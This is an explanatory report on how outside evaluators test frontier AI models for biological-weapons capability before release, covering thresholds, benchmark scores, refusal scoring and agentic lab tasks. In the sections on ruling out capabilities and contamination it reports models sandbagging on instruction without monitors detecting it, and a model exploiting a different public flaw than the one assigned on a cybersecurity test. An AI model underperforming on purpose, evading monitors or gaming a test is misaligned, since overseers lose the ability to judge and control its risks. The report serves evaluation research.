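# Early warning signs of dangerous AI capability: what outside evaluators can and cannot detect before release

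## Warning signs, outside evaluators and how a pre-release test works

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Before releasing one, a developer may let outside organisations test whether it could help someone cause serious harm, especially with biological weapons. These organisations, called external evaluators, can be private or governmental. They look for warning signs, which are observations made before any harm occurs that raise the probability that a model can help cause serious harm.

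A warning sign requires much less than proof. If a model answers questions about laboratory virology better than most virologists do, that is a warning sign, even though nobody yet knows whether the answers would help an attacker. Lead time, the time between a usable warning and the harm it warns of, also matters, because a sign that appears a week before an attack leaves people few ways to respond. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, make this problem worse because their developers can neither monitor their use nor withdraw them after release.

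Five evaluators appear repeatedly in the published record. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic biological risks, writes its own biology tests, runs them on unreleased models and publishes its own reports. The UK government founded its AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023, and the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of research on more than 30 systems, covering biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Its nearest American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit best known for measuring the length of tasks, in human working time, that an AI system can finish unaided. Apollo Research tests models for deception, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, lists Apollo and AISI as outside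 evaluators of the model's alignment. METR's and Apollo's work bears on biology mostly indirectly, because a model's ability to work alone for days, or to hide what it can do, affects how far its biology score can be trusted.

### Ability, safeguards, help and risk

Four questions are easy to confuse: what a model can do, what its safeguards let through, how much it helps a person, and how much danger it adds to the world.

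A model can be able to give dangerous help that its safeguards stop it from giving. Companies that make DNA to order screen what their customers ask for, and SecureBio has a test of whether a model can help someone evade that screening. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives results from late 2026 for several versions of OpenAI's flagship model. The version without biological safeguards scored 69.8%, while the versions with the full public safeguards refused every request. A reader needs both results to judge what the model can do and whether customers can get that help.

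Safeguards are the trained refusals, filters, account checks and monitoring that limit harmful use. A finding about them covers only the set-up and attacks that the evaluator tested. When SecureBio assessed an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, it did not systematically test whether the safeguards withstood jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into answering what it would otherwise refuse. It therefore left open whether a highly motivated user could get past them.

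Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with the model than with other resources such as the internet. To measure it, evaluators have to compare people who have the model with people who don't, because testing the model alone doesn't show how much it helps them. The UK AI Security Institute found that non-experts who wrote laboratory protocols with the help of frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with people who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). This is a large effect on written protocols, but it is unclear how much of it would carry over to laboratory work, which also depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions convey poorly.

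NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, and Concordia AI convene a working group of people from organisations that test models in China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice*, the group's founding document, covers tests of capability, tests of safeguards and studies of uplift, and states that "None of these evaluations directly measure biological risk." Before concluding that a finding changes the risk, NTI wants a threat model that names the attacker, the setting in which the AI is available and the path to harm. It also wants evidence that the measured ability would remove or weaken an obstacle on that path, or make the harm worse. A higher score on a knowledge test may mean little if the attacker still lacks materials, hands-on expertise or a laboratory. An ability to work out why an experiment failed could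 mean much more if it gets the attacker past a step that would otherwise have stopped them. A model can therefore outperform experts on a test while the risk barely changes. The change in risk depends largely on which obstacle is holding the attacker back, and a test score cannot establish that.

### From checkpoint to decision

SecureBio dated each stage of its work on GPT-6.2 Astra, which makes that test a convenient one to follow.

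The test began on 26 October 2026, when OpenAI gave SecureBio access to pre-release checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved before its public release. SecureBio asks for checkpoints as close as possible to what the developer will deploy, including the tools and settings that users will have. They rarely match the final version exactly, because the developer is usually still working on the model. In this case, OpenAI sent updated versions on 6 November.

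The evaluator then needs versions of the same model with different levels of safeguards. One version of GPT-6.2 Astra had its biological classifiers switched off. Classifiers are filters outside the model that screen its inputs and outputs, so without them the only protection left was the refusals that OpenAI had trained into the model. Another version lacked the trained refusals as well. This is called a helpful-only model, or "railfree" in some reports, and developers use it to measure underlying ability but do not release it. The remaining versions had the full production safeguards. Testing only these would show what an ordinary user gets, but not what someone would get by defeating the safeguards or stealing the model.

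SecureBio ran four kinds of test. Its knowledge tests are benchmarks, fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, which allow comparison between models. Its agentic tasks require the model to carry out many steps, using software tools and acting on the results. A separate benchmark mixes hazardous and harmless questions to test whether the model refuses the hazardous ones and answers the rest. SecureBio's virologists also questioned the model themselves. Results on all four depend on how much effort goes into elicitation, the use of prompts, tools or further training to bring out a model's full ability. Small choices can change a score, and NTI gives the example of setting a model's reasoning effort to "high" instead of "max". Evaluators do not always report this setting.

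A model that declines a question has not shown whether it knows the answer, so evaluators often calculate a refusal-adjusted score. SecureBio leaves out refused questions, while OpenAI counts them as correct, which gives a deliberately high estimate of what the model could do. The evaluator or the developer then compares the score with those of human experts on the same questions, and the developer also compares it with a threshold it has set.

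SecureBio delivered preliminary findings on 30 October, four days after getting access. The most important was that the version with classifiers off refused 2.1% of requests in the DNA-screening test, whereas earlier pre-release checkpoints, also with classifiers off, had refused all of them. OpenAI supplied an updated version, which refused every request. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November, 22 days after the test began.

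The episode is decent evidence that outside testing can change a product, but weaker evidence that it can do more. The production filters had blocked these requests throughout, so the repair was to a second layer of protection. SecureBio points out that this layer is worth having because users may get around classifiers and developers may switch them off for trusted customers. No one has reported that the repair caused OpenAI any delay. The developer decides whether a finding can stop a release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards and the company's leadership decides. External evaluators supply evidence but have no vote, and how much they may see and publish varies between tests.

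### What the thresholds mean

A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance by a developer or a government, that calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High level could add to the danger from known ways of causing severe harm, while one at the Critical level could create ways that did not exist before. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. It reaches Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the full engineering process without human intervention. OpenAI's policy is not to deploy a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. For a Critical model, OpenAI also requires such safeguards during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

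AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that High could refer to enabling 0.01% of novices or 100% of them. The complaint is fair, because two careful people could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a model had reached High. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a new version of the framework was on the way. High and Critical were still in use in November, when OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) sorted its biological tests under those two levels. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported a High rating in biology and chemistry for both models in that release.

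Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, draws a similar distinction in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The lower threshold covers non-novel weapons. A model meets it if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then deploy, chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophe. The higher threshold covers novel weapons capable of consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. A model meets it if a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes could use it to take such a weapon from design to deployment, and the same team would have had to recruit one of a few hundred world-leading specialists if it had nothing better than the AI models of 2023.

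Anthropic's thresholds extend to the use of a weapon, while OpenAI's High level is about creating a threat. OpenAI's Critical level also has an alternative condition about full automation that Anthropic's thresholds lack. A model could in principle cross one company's threshold and not the other's. The thresholds can also change. Anthropic revised its novel-weapons threshold in May 2026, saying it did so to track the threat better. The consequences of crossing a threshold vary too. For the lower threshold, Anthropic plans to keep or improve its existing protections, which include classifiers, access controls and measures against theft of the model. For the higher one, it would extend protections at least as strong to more kinds of use. Its policy also includes stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it cannot commit to following alone.

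None of these definitions includes a test score. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. OpenAI uses what it calls indicative thresholds, mostly based on expert performance. Its results for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, show how it turns scores into a rating.

| Test used for the High level | Indicative threshold | GPT-6 Astra | Counting refusals as correct |
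|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, some questions with images | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Repairing published lab protocols | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, multiple choice | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Repairing unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

In the multiple-choice test, the rating depends on how refusals are scored. The model falls short of the threshold without a correction for refusals, but clears it easily with OpenAI's correction. Leaving out the refused questions, as SecureBio does, would give about 86%, which also clears the threshold. The choice between the two methods doesn't change the outcome here, but it could if the result were closer to the threshold.

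The model scored above the line on three of the four tests, and OpenAI concluded that it should be "precautionarily treated as High". The caution is warranted because two of those three tests may have reached saturation, the point at which scores are so high that a test no longer separates models. OpenAI is considering retiring them. More importantly, the High level is about novices, but all four are written tests that compare a model with experts, and no novice took part in any of them. OpenAI has also run laboratory studies of uplift, and it says that more of them might change its conclusion.

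### Showing a danger and ruling one out

The word "precautionarily" matters because failing to rule out a danger is different from showing that it is present. OpenAI had faced the same situation earlier, when it launched ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could operate a browser and other software. It activated the safeguards for High biological capability while stating in *ChatGPT agent* that it lacked "definitive evidence" of the relevant ability. A High rating can therefore mean that a company has seen the danger or that it can no longer confidently rule it out, and readers who always assume the first will overestimate what the tests found.

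One clear success on a relevant task may be enough to show that a model can do something, but to show that it cannot, the evaluator has to argue from failures, and a model can fail for reasons unrelated to its ability. According to NTI, a low score helps to rule out a capability only if the test was sensitive to that capability and the evaluator adequately elicited the model's performance.

OpenAI's judgment that GPT-6 Astra was below Critical in biology is an argument of this kind. It rests on four tests in which the model predicts the results of laboratory experiments, and the model stayed below the threshold in every one. OpenAI took some sensible precautions, such as testing a helpful-only version and using unpublished data that the model could not have memorised. But the tasks are less dangerous than the work they stand in for. The company calls the thresholds for the three new tests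 difficult to set, and it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. In the remaining test the model scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600, which is not a wide margin for a provisional threshold. On an older test, which OpenAI was about to retire, GPT-6 Astra scored zero, whereas its predecessor had scored 7.6%. A decline in biology ability alone is unlikely to explain that drop.

Ruling out a dangerous capability is even harder if the model can affect the result. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, and sandbagging is deliberate underperformance in a test. The UK AI Security Institute, whose report covers models released up to October 2025, found that models could sometimes sandbag when told to, but saw no evidence that they did so unprompted. By September 2026, OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra could underperform when instructed to,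 and that even monitors built to catch this did not detect it. The finding gives no sign that the model held back on the biology tests, but it does mean that a low score needs more support than it used to. Anthropic described a related difficulty in February 2026 with its threshold for automated AI research. Ruling the threshold out with confidence was getting harder and depended on judgments "more subjective than we would like".

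### Missed dangers and false alarms

A test can miss a dangerous model or flag a harmless one. The chance that a flagged model is dangerous depends on how often the test makes each error and on how common dangerous models are.

Suppose evaluators test 100 models, 5 of which are dangerous. The test catches 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 20% of the rest. On average, it will flag 4.5 dangerous models and 19 harmless ones, so only 4.5 of the 23.5 flags, or about 19%, will be correct.

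A pass looks much more reassuring. On average, 0.5 of the 76.5 models that pass are dangerous, or about one in 150. But this depends on the assumption that the test catches 90% of dangerous models, which is the figure evaluators find hardest to establish. If weak elicitation cut that rate to 50%, about one in 31 models that pass would be dangerous, and evaluators could not tell from the scores that the rate had fallen.

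The share of dangerous models matters just as much. If 50 of the 100 were dangerous, the same test would produce 45 correct flags and 10 false ones, so 82% of its flags would be correct. Nobody knows the true share for frontier models, but it presumably rises as they improve. A flag that warranted little concern one year may therefore justify halting a release a few years later, even if the test hasn't changed.

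Requiring a model to fail a second test before evaluators act reduces false alarms but means missing more dangerous models. Suppose the second test has the same error rates as the first and the errors are independent. About half of the remaining flags would then be right, but the number of dangerous models missed would nearly double, from 0.5 to 0.95 of the original 5. The errors are probably not independent, since two quizzes about laboratory work are likely to give the same wrong result for the same model. A trial with human participants would be a better check on a quiz than another quiz.

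How many false alarms to accept depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A false alarm puts restrictions on a harmless model, which irritates biologists and slows some useful research. A missed danger could lead to an epidemic. It can therefore be reasonable to add safeguards in response to flags that are wrong four times out of five. But it is much harder to keep a company or a government responding to flags after the first several prove false.

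## Tests of biological knowledge

The most common way to find out what a model knows about biology is to give it an exam. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025) examined the biological risk tests that AI companies reported with their latest models. Question sets that a computer can mark made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, half of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Ho and Berg, writing for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, judged the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) much more informative than the other exams in common use. The nonprofits SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published the VCT in April 2025.

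### The Virology Capabilities Test

VCT has 322 questions about laboratory virology, written and reviewed by virologists who had a PhD or were studying for one. Each question describes a laboratory situation, sometimes with an image, and lists between four and ten statements about it. A model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false ones.

Most of the questions are about working out why an experiment failed or how to fix it. They cover methods that could be used for either medicine or misuse, such as isolating viruses and altering their genes. SecureBio left out overtly hazardous material, so a high score means that a model knows how to get virology experiments to work, which falls short of knowing how to make a weapon.

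All-or-nothing marking makes guessing nearly useless. Four statements can be true or false in 16 combinations, so a blind guess succeeds about 6% of the time, and with ten statements the chance falls to about 0.1%. The marking also widens the gap in scores between good and very good performers. Suppose every question had six statements and each judgment were independent of the others. Someone who judged 78% of statements correctly would score 0.78⁶, or about 23%, while someone who judged 92% correctly would score about 61%. The average expert and the best models of late 2026 score close to these two figures. The models score nearly three times as high as the experts, but in this simplified picture they get 8 statements in 100 wrong and the experts get 22 wrong.

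The expert average of 22.1% comes from 36 virologists, who could use the internet and answered questions only in their own specialities. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, an online post about the new test, OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% and outperformed 94% of the experts on the questions within their specialities. A year later, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro became the first model that SecureBio found to beat every expert, and GPT-5.5 did the same in April 2026.

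Scores have mostly kept rising. The table draws on SecureBio's successive reports, including its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. The result for Claude Mythos Preview comes from *RSP Evaluations*, an online summary of Anthropic's safety report on that model.

| Who took the test | Date | VCT score |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists, average | April 2025 | 22.1% |
| OpenAI o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% |
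| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 52.0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 57.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | about 54% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 57.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | about 61% |

On SecureBio's chart, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 is about level with GPT-6.2 Astra, so more than one company has reached this standard.

OpenAI ran the same 322 questions on GPT-6 Astra and reported 55.8%, two points below SecureBio's score. Refusals probably explain part of the gap, because SecureBio leaves refused questions out and OpenAI's basic score gives no credit for them. SecureBio was also testing a pre-release checkpoint. When OpenAI counts refusals as correct, its figure rises to 63.1%. The three published scores for GPT-6 Astra on these questions therefore span more than seven points, while SecureBio measured an improvement of only about three points from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2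 Astra. A comparison between two models is more reliable when both scores come from the same evaluator and use the same scoring rule.

Small differences in score still deserve some suspicion. SecureBio ran the test at least ten times and reported GPT-5.5's score as 52.0% ± 0.3%. A margin that narrow can only reflect how much the model's score varies between runs on the same questions. With a different 322 questions of the same kind, the score could easily have moved by three points. This affects comparisons between models less, because they all answer the same questions, but a three-point gain is still small.

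SecureBio has also written a second version, VCT-v2, which is harder to pass by shortcuts. Multiple-choice tests often allow shortcuts because the wording of an answer can give away whether it is right. GPT-6 Astra scored 57.8% on the original and 57.7% on the new version, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both. If shortcuts had produced much of the earlier success, scores on the new version should be lower, so these two models' scores seem to reflect real knowledge.

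### Other exams and other experts

World Class Bio, also from SecureBio, tests knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. Its 96 questions cover advanced subjects, such as experimental design and what a finding in one species implies about another. Models answer in their own words, and a marker grades each answer using a rubric that lists what it must and must not contain.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% on this test in June 2026, higher than any human expert who had taken it. GPT-6 Astra scored 61.6% in September, and SecureBio also reported a lower score for GPT-6.2 Astra in November. OpenAI's models were improving on VCT over the same months. An observer who followed only VCT would have concluded that biological ability was climbing steadily, while one who followed only this test would have concluded that it had peaked in June. SecureBio reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed mixed changes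 and no distinct step up.

The version of the model also matters. A pre-release checkpoint of GPT-5.5 scored 53.2% on World Class Bio in April. Two months later, SecureBio put GPT-5.6 Sol about nine points ahead of GPT-5.5, which implies a score of about 59% for GPT-5.5. A later version of GPT-5.5 or different test settings could explain the six-point difference, which is about as large as the drop from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra.

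The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has written its own exams, Biology QA and Chemistry QA, which cover general knowledge, experiment design and laboratory techniques. A model first outscored the institute's biologists in 2024. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* gives an expert baseline of 48% for chemistry, but for biology it gives 38% in a chart and 40–50% in the text. The experts held PhDs or had equivalent professional experience, such as four or more years in biosecurity policy. Someone from a policy background may know little about laboratory technique, so outscoring this group is less impressive than outscoring practising virologists in their own specialities.

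"Expert level" depends a good deal on which experts took the test and how the evaluator combined their scores. SecureBio's experts often answer only some of the questions. GPT-5.5 outperformed all but one of them on World Class Bio, and that person had answered only two questions. For three of its four High-level tests, OpenAI sets the threshold at the 80th percentile of expert scores. On VCT, that is 31%, well above the average virologist's score. TroubleshootingBench, a set of 156 questions about errors in unpublished laboratory protocols, had only 12 expert participants, so the 80th percentile is roughly the third-best score, and one more strong participant could have moved it noticeably.

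For its remaining High-level test, on tacit knowledge, OpenAI sets the bar at 80%, which is how often the experts' most common answer to a question is right. Pooling answers tends to cancel out individual mistakes, so this bar is usually higher than a typical expert could reach alone.

### Scoring the questions a model refuses

The tacit-knowledge test is the one where GPT-6 Astra's result depended on how refusals were treated. OpenAI built it with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. It has 60 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Some cover things a person could learn only by tracking down the right specialist, and others cover things people learn only by trying a procedure themselves. A model needs 48 correct answers to reach the 80% threshold.

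GPT-6 Astra answered 38 of 60 questions correctly, for a basic score of 63.3%. Counting refusals as correct raises the score to 90%, or 54 questions, so the model must have refused 16 questions and got the remaining 6 wrong. OpenAI's count of refusals includes replies in which the model deliberately held back part of the answer.

| Treatment of the 16 refusals | Calculation | Score | Reaches 80%? |
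|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as wrong | 38 of 60 | 63.3% | No |
| Left out | 38 of 44 | 86.4% | Yes |
| Counted as correct | 54 of 60 | 90.0% | Yes |

Each rule relies on a guess about how the model would have answered the 16 questions it refused. Counting refusals as wrong assumes that it would have got all 16 wrong, which is hard to believe when it got 38 of the other 44 right. Counting them as correct assumes that it would have got them all right. Leaving them out assumes that it would have done as well on them as on the rest, although the refused questions were presumably more sensitive and may also have been harder.

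To reach the threshold, GPT-6 Astra needed to know the answers to 10 of the 16 questions it did not answer. Blind guessing would have got about 4 right, for a total score of 70%. At its success rate on the questions it did answer, it would have got about 14 right. Its knowledge was therefore probably above the threshold, but the margin is not large for a test of only 60 questions. A model with a long-run success rate of exactly 80% could score anywhere from about 70% to 90% on such a test by chance.

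Both corrections become unreliable when refusals are common. Under OpenAI's rule, a model that refused everything would score 100%, and training a model to refuse more often would raise its score without changing its ability. Something like this happened with GPT-6 Astra, which refused considerably more often than earlier models on some of the High-level tests. OpenAI attributed the large jumps in some scores mostly to safety training.

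SecureBio's rule has the opposite weakness, because a model can do well by answering a few questions that happen to suit it. Claude Opus 4, an older Anthropic model, refused more than 90% of the questions on SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. On the rest, it scored higher than GPT-5.5, which refused almost nothing. A ranking based on those scores would be close to meaningless, and SecureBio marks results with many refusals on its charts so that readers can discount them.

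Testing a helpful-only version of the model, as OpenAI does for the Critical level, avoids most of this guesswork. But removing a model's refusals takes further training, which may affect its other abilities. When OpenAI tested how well GPT-6 Astra could predict the effects of changes to a protein, the ordinary version scored 0.40 and the helpful-only version 0.35. OpenAI reports the higher score, which is sensible when the purpose is to measure the most a model can do.

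Refusals also don't reliably show which questions are dangerous. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, Turner (2026) describes using a team of AI agents to fact-check a scholarly review of biosecurity tests. Nearly every model refused part of the work because of its subject, and Turner finished the checking by hand.

### Saturation and contamination

OpenAI may retire two tests because of saturation, the tacit-knowledge test and TroubleshootingBench. GPT-6 Astra's corrected score of 90% on the tacit-knowledge test was similar to those of earlier models, so the test no longer separates them. The case is less clear for TroubleshootingBench, where a corrected score of 63.5% appears to leave plenty of room for improvement. OpenAI writes only that this test "may be approaching saturation". A test can reach its practical ceiling well below 100% if some of its answers are open to dispute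 or the marking is very strict.

A threshold can stop being useful long before a test is saturated. OpenAI's threshold on VCT is 31%. o3 was well above it in April 2025, and every later model in the table has passed it. VCT scores still distinguish between models, but passing 31% is no longer informative for a frontier model. Similarly, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that Anthropic already treats several of its models as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training. Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.1 therefore concentrated on whether the model could replace expert researchers or speed them up.

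Another problem is contamination, where a model can score well from memory because its training data included the test's questions or answers. OpenAI suspects that this inflated GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on a cybersecurity test. After failing to exploit the software flaw it was assigned, the model recalled a different flaw that was already public and exploited that one instead, which a marker checking only the final result would have missed.

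Evaluators guard against contamination by keeping questions private or by writing questions whose answers are not on the internet. OpenAI never published its tacit-knowledge test, and it built TroubleshootingBench from protocols that scientists had used in their own laboratories and that were not available online. OpenAI may retire both tests, which would leave VCT, on which leading models passed OpenAI's threshold long ago, and ProtocolQA, which consists of published protocols with errors added.

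GPT-6 Astra still scores below the threshold on ProtocolQA, but Ho and Berg question whether the test's artificial errors resemble the ones people make in practice. They also point out that an attacker could look up the correct protocol. OpenAI was still using TroubleshootingBench at the end of October, when its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) included it among the biology tests for a model aimed at life-science research.

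Evaluators can replace a worn-out test with questions about unpublished results. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, highlights Bio-Probe, for which OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics. The model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. It cannot have memorised the outcome. But 21 results make a very small test, and OpenAI will need new ones as the academics publish their work. OpenAI describes Bio-Probe as exploratory.

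Falling scores are also hard to interpret. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) noted that the new model's results on OpenAI's High-level biology tests had "regressed slightly" and raised the possibility of sandbagging, though more from a general concern than because of these scores. More frequent refusals or ordinary variation between runs could produce the same drop. SecureBio, meanwhile, had measured a small improvement on VCT.

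### From exam scores to risk

Ho and Berg concluded in June 2025 that the existing tests did not provide strong evidence that AI models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons. In their view, a model that scores badly on these tests probably adds little danger, but a high score is very ambiguous because the tests leave out much of the real task, including manual skill and access to a laboratory.

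VCT also doesn't test whether a beginner could describe a failed experiment well enough for a model to be much help. The question writer has already noticed what matters and described it accurately. A beginner would have to do this alone, and might easily omit the one detail that explains the failure.

Ho and Berg don't think the objections are decisive. Much tacit knowledge isn't manual, and expert virologists do not seem to rank manual skill far above the other obstacles. Many people also already have access to suitable laboratories. Anthropic had just tightened its safeguards for Claude Opus 4, saying it could no longer clearly rule out the danger, and Ho and Berg think that decision was largely right.

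Researchers have since begun to study the gap between scores and danger directly. Turner, who has spent about 15 years in and around biodefence, devoted most of the 2026 review to what biosecurity tests measure and how far that is from estimating real-world risk. Developers acknowledge part of the problem. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduced 100 tasks based on raw experimental data. The company explained that tests built from the charts and images in scientific papers may miss the failed experiments, unclear images and conflicting observations of ordinary laboratory work.

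The reasons for keeping the exams are mostly practical. An evaluator can run one on every new checkpoint within days, and Ho and Berg consider such question sets the only kind of test whose scores can easily be compared over time and between companies. Laboratory trials with people would provide stronger evidence, but they are so expensive that Ho and Berg suggest running them perhaps every six months instead of for every release. Between trials, an exam can at least show whether anything has changed.

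SecureBio designed its Bio Capabilities Index to make such changes visible. The index combines a model's results on several tests, including some computer-based tasks, into a single score, which has risen clearly over successive generations of models. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* uses the index to argue that governments should prepare for dangerous biological capabilities before a model surprises them, as Claude Mythos did with its ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software.

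Some newer models score lower on the index than older ones from the same family because they refuse more of the questions, so a fall in the index can mean better safeguards and no loss of ability. SecureBio says that models are still improving on the tasks they answer. Averaging can also conceal opposite changes on individual tests, such as the recent rise in scores on VCT and fall on World Class Bio.

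A commenter on SecureBio's article asked how anyone could prove that a model with a higher index score makes a non-expert more dangerous in a real laboratory, and isn't just better at passing tests. To find out, researchers would have to give similar groups of novices models with different scores and see whether the novices' laboratory work improved with the score. SecureBio does not expect a single clear line in biology between safe and dangerous ability, so even with a well-calibrated index, governments would have to decide how high a score to accept.

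## Computer-based tasks and expert questioning

Agentic tasks require the model to plan its work and correct its own mistakes. This is closer to what a scientist does at a computer than answering exam questions is, so success is better evidence that the model could help with real research.

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight frontier models on three such tasks, which SecureBio had written for its own testing. In one, the model designs short pieces of DNA that will join correctly into a longer sequence. In another, it programs a liquid-handling robot, which measures and mixes small volumes of liquid, to carry out a routine DNA-joining procedure. The third concerns the screening of DNA orders. Scores on SecureBio's tests of this kind rose through September 2026, although SecureBio doubted that the best answers would be useful in practice.

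Each model attempted each task ten times and could run code. For the robot task, it could also search the web and test its program in a simulator. Software then checked the answer against fixed criteria and gave partial credit, so the score did not depend on anyone's opinion.

Every model beat the median human expert on every task it did not refuse. On the DNA-design task, the experts averaged 0.33 out of 1, while the models scored between 0.70 and 1.00. On the robot task, the experts averaged 0.20 and the models scored between 0.51 and 1.00.

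These gaps probably exaggerate the difference in biological skill, because both tasks required the experts to write code, whereas a biologist would normally design DNA pieces with a dedicated program or by hand. The experts had a PhD or equivalent experience and at least two years of programming in Python, and they could spend up to five hours on a task. Liu and colleagues corrected simple syntax errors before scoring but still found other coding errors in several of the experts' answers. Only nine people completed the robot task. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* acknowledges that the models outpaced the experts most consistently at coding, and that the benchmark covers a small part of what an attacker would need. Still, a model that can do the programming removes a real obstacle for someone who can't.

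Unlike most computer-based tests, the robot task has also been checked in a real laboratory. In June 2025, a human assistant gave OpenAI's o4-mini-high the instructions from a commercial kit, told it where the materials were and sent it photographs of the robot. The model then wrote the robot's program. When the robot's software rejected the program, the assistant passed on the error message and the model corrected the fault. All three attempts produced the intended DNA.

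The model did better in the laboratory than on the simulator benchmark. Liu and colleagues suspect that it sometimes submitted a program in the benchmark without testing it thoroughly, while in the laboratory a human assistant kept running the program until the errors stopped. The benchmark score therefore seems to have understated what the model could do with modest human help. However, the assistant had also prepared the materials and the machine, and the procedure was very routine for molecular biology.

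### Protein design and rebuilding published tools

ABLE, another SecureBio benchmark, has nine tasks covering a longer project, the design of a protein. The model writes a plan for the whole project, finds and prepares the structure of an existing protein, decides which parts to change, chooses and runs design software, and picks the most promising results. The software includes specialised biological AI models, which predict a protein's shape or propose new sequences. Such tools are rapidly increasing in number and capability, according to RAND, a nonprofit research institute. They usually take training to use, so a general-purpose model that can operate them might allow people without that training to use them.

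Refusals have spoiled much of the evidence from ABLE. GPT-5.5 refused so often on most of the tasks that SecureBio could conclude little from the rest. In the planning task, the model declined in every run, but in many runs it then offered an "alternative" plan that met many of the criteria for the original one. Counting refusals therefore overstates how much help the model withheld. A refusal-adjusted score is also flawed, because it discards runs in which the model showed that it could do the work. GPT-5.6 Sol later got the best results on every ABLE task it attempted, but it refused the highest-level planning.

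Even without refusals, ABLE would not show whether a model could finish a whole project, because it scores each step separately. Suppose a model completed each of the nine steps 90% of the time and its failures were independent. It would complete all nine only 39% of the time, or 63% of the time if its success rate per step were 95%. A real agent can notice a failure and try again, which would improve these odds, but a bad early decision can also cause later steps to fail.

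ReproBAIT tests agents on a complete project. The agent receives the scientific literature on a biological AI tool and has to build a working version of the tool. Its score is the rebuilt tool's performance as a percentage of the performance the original developers published. If models can do this reliably, developers will gain less protection from withholding a tool they have described in a paper.

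In September 2026, SecureBio found that the helpful-only version of GPT-6 Astra recovered 83% of published performance on average across six tasks. OpenAI, which published the result, also gave a score of 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks, so the new model was 14 points ahead. SecureBio had reported an average of 82% for GPT-5.6 Sol in June, presumably using different tasks or settings, and comparing that figure with the newer model's 83% would make the improvement look much smaller. With only six tasks, an improvement of 60 points on one of them would raise the average by 10 points even if the other scores stayed the same.

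SecureBio reported in December that the helpful-only version of GPT-6.2 Astra scored between 77.9% and 106.6%, depending on the task. A score above 100% means the rebuilt tool outperformed the published one. This range can't be compared directly with the earlier averages, but it shows that at least some of these tools can now be rebuilt without their original developers.

### OpenAI's tests for the Critical threshold

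In OpenAI's four tests for the Critical level, the model predicts the results of experiments on biology that is harmless or nearly so. One test uses a virus adapted for gene therapy, another a well-studied human protein, and another viruses that infect only bacteria. The fourth, on cell entry, uses measurements from disabled viruses that could not reproduce. The three tests newer than the gene-therapy one rely on unpublished data.

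| What the model predicts | Measure | Provisional threshold | GPT-6 Astra's best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well altered shells of a gene-therapy virus package their contents | Rank correlation | 0.600 | 0.528 |
| How small changes affect a human protein's function | R² | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| How well virus proteins allow entry into cells from different mammals | Composite score | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Which mutations appear as bacterial viruses evolve | Negative log-likelihood (lower is better) | 9.40 | 12.58 |

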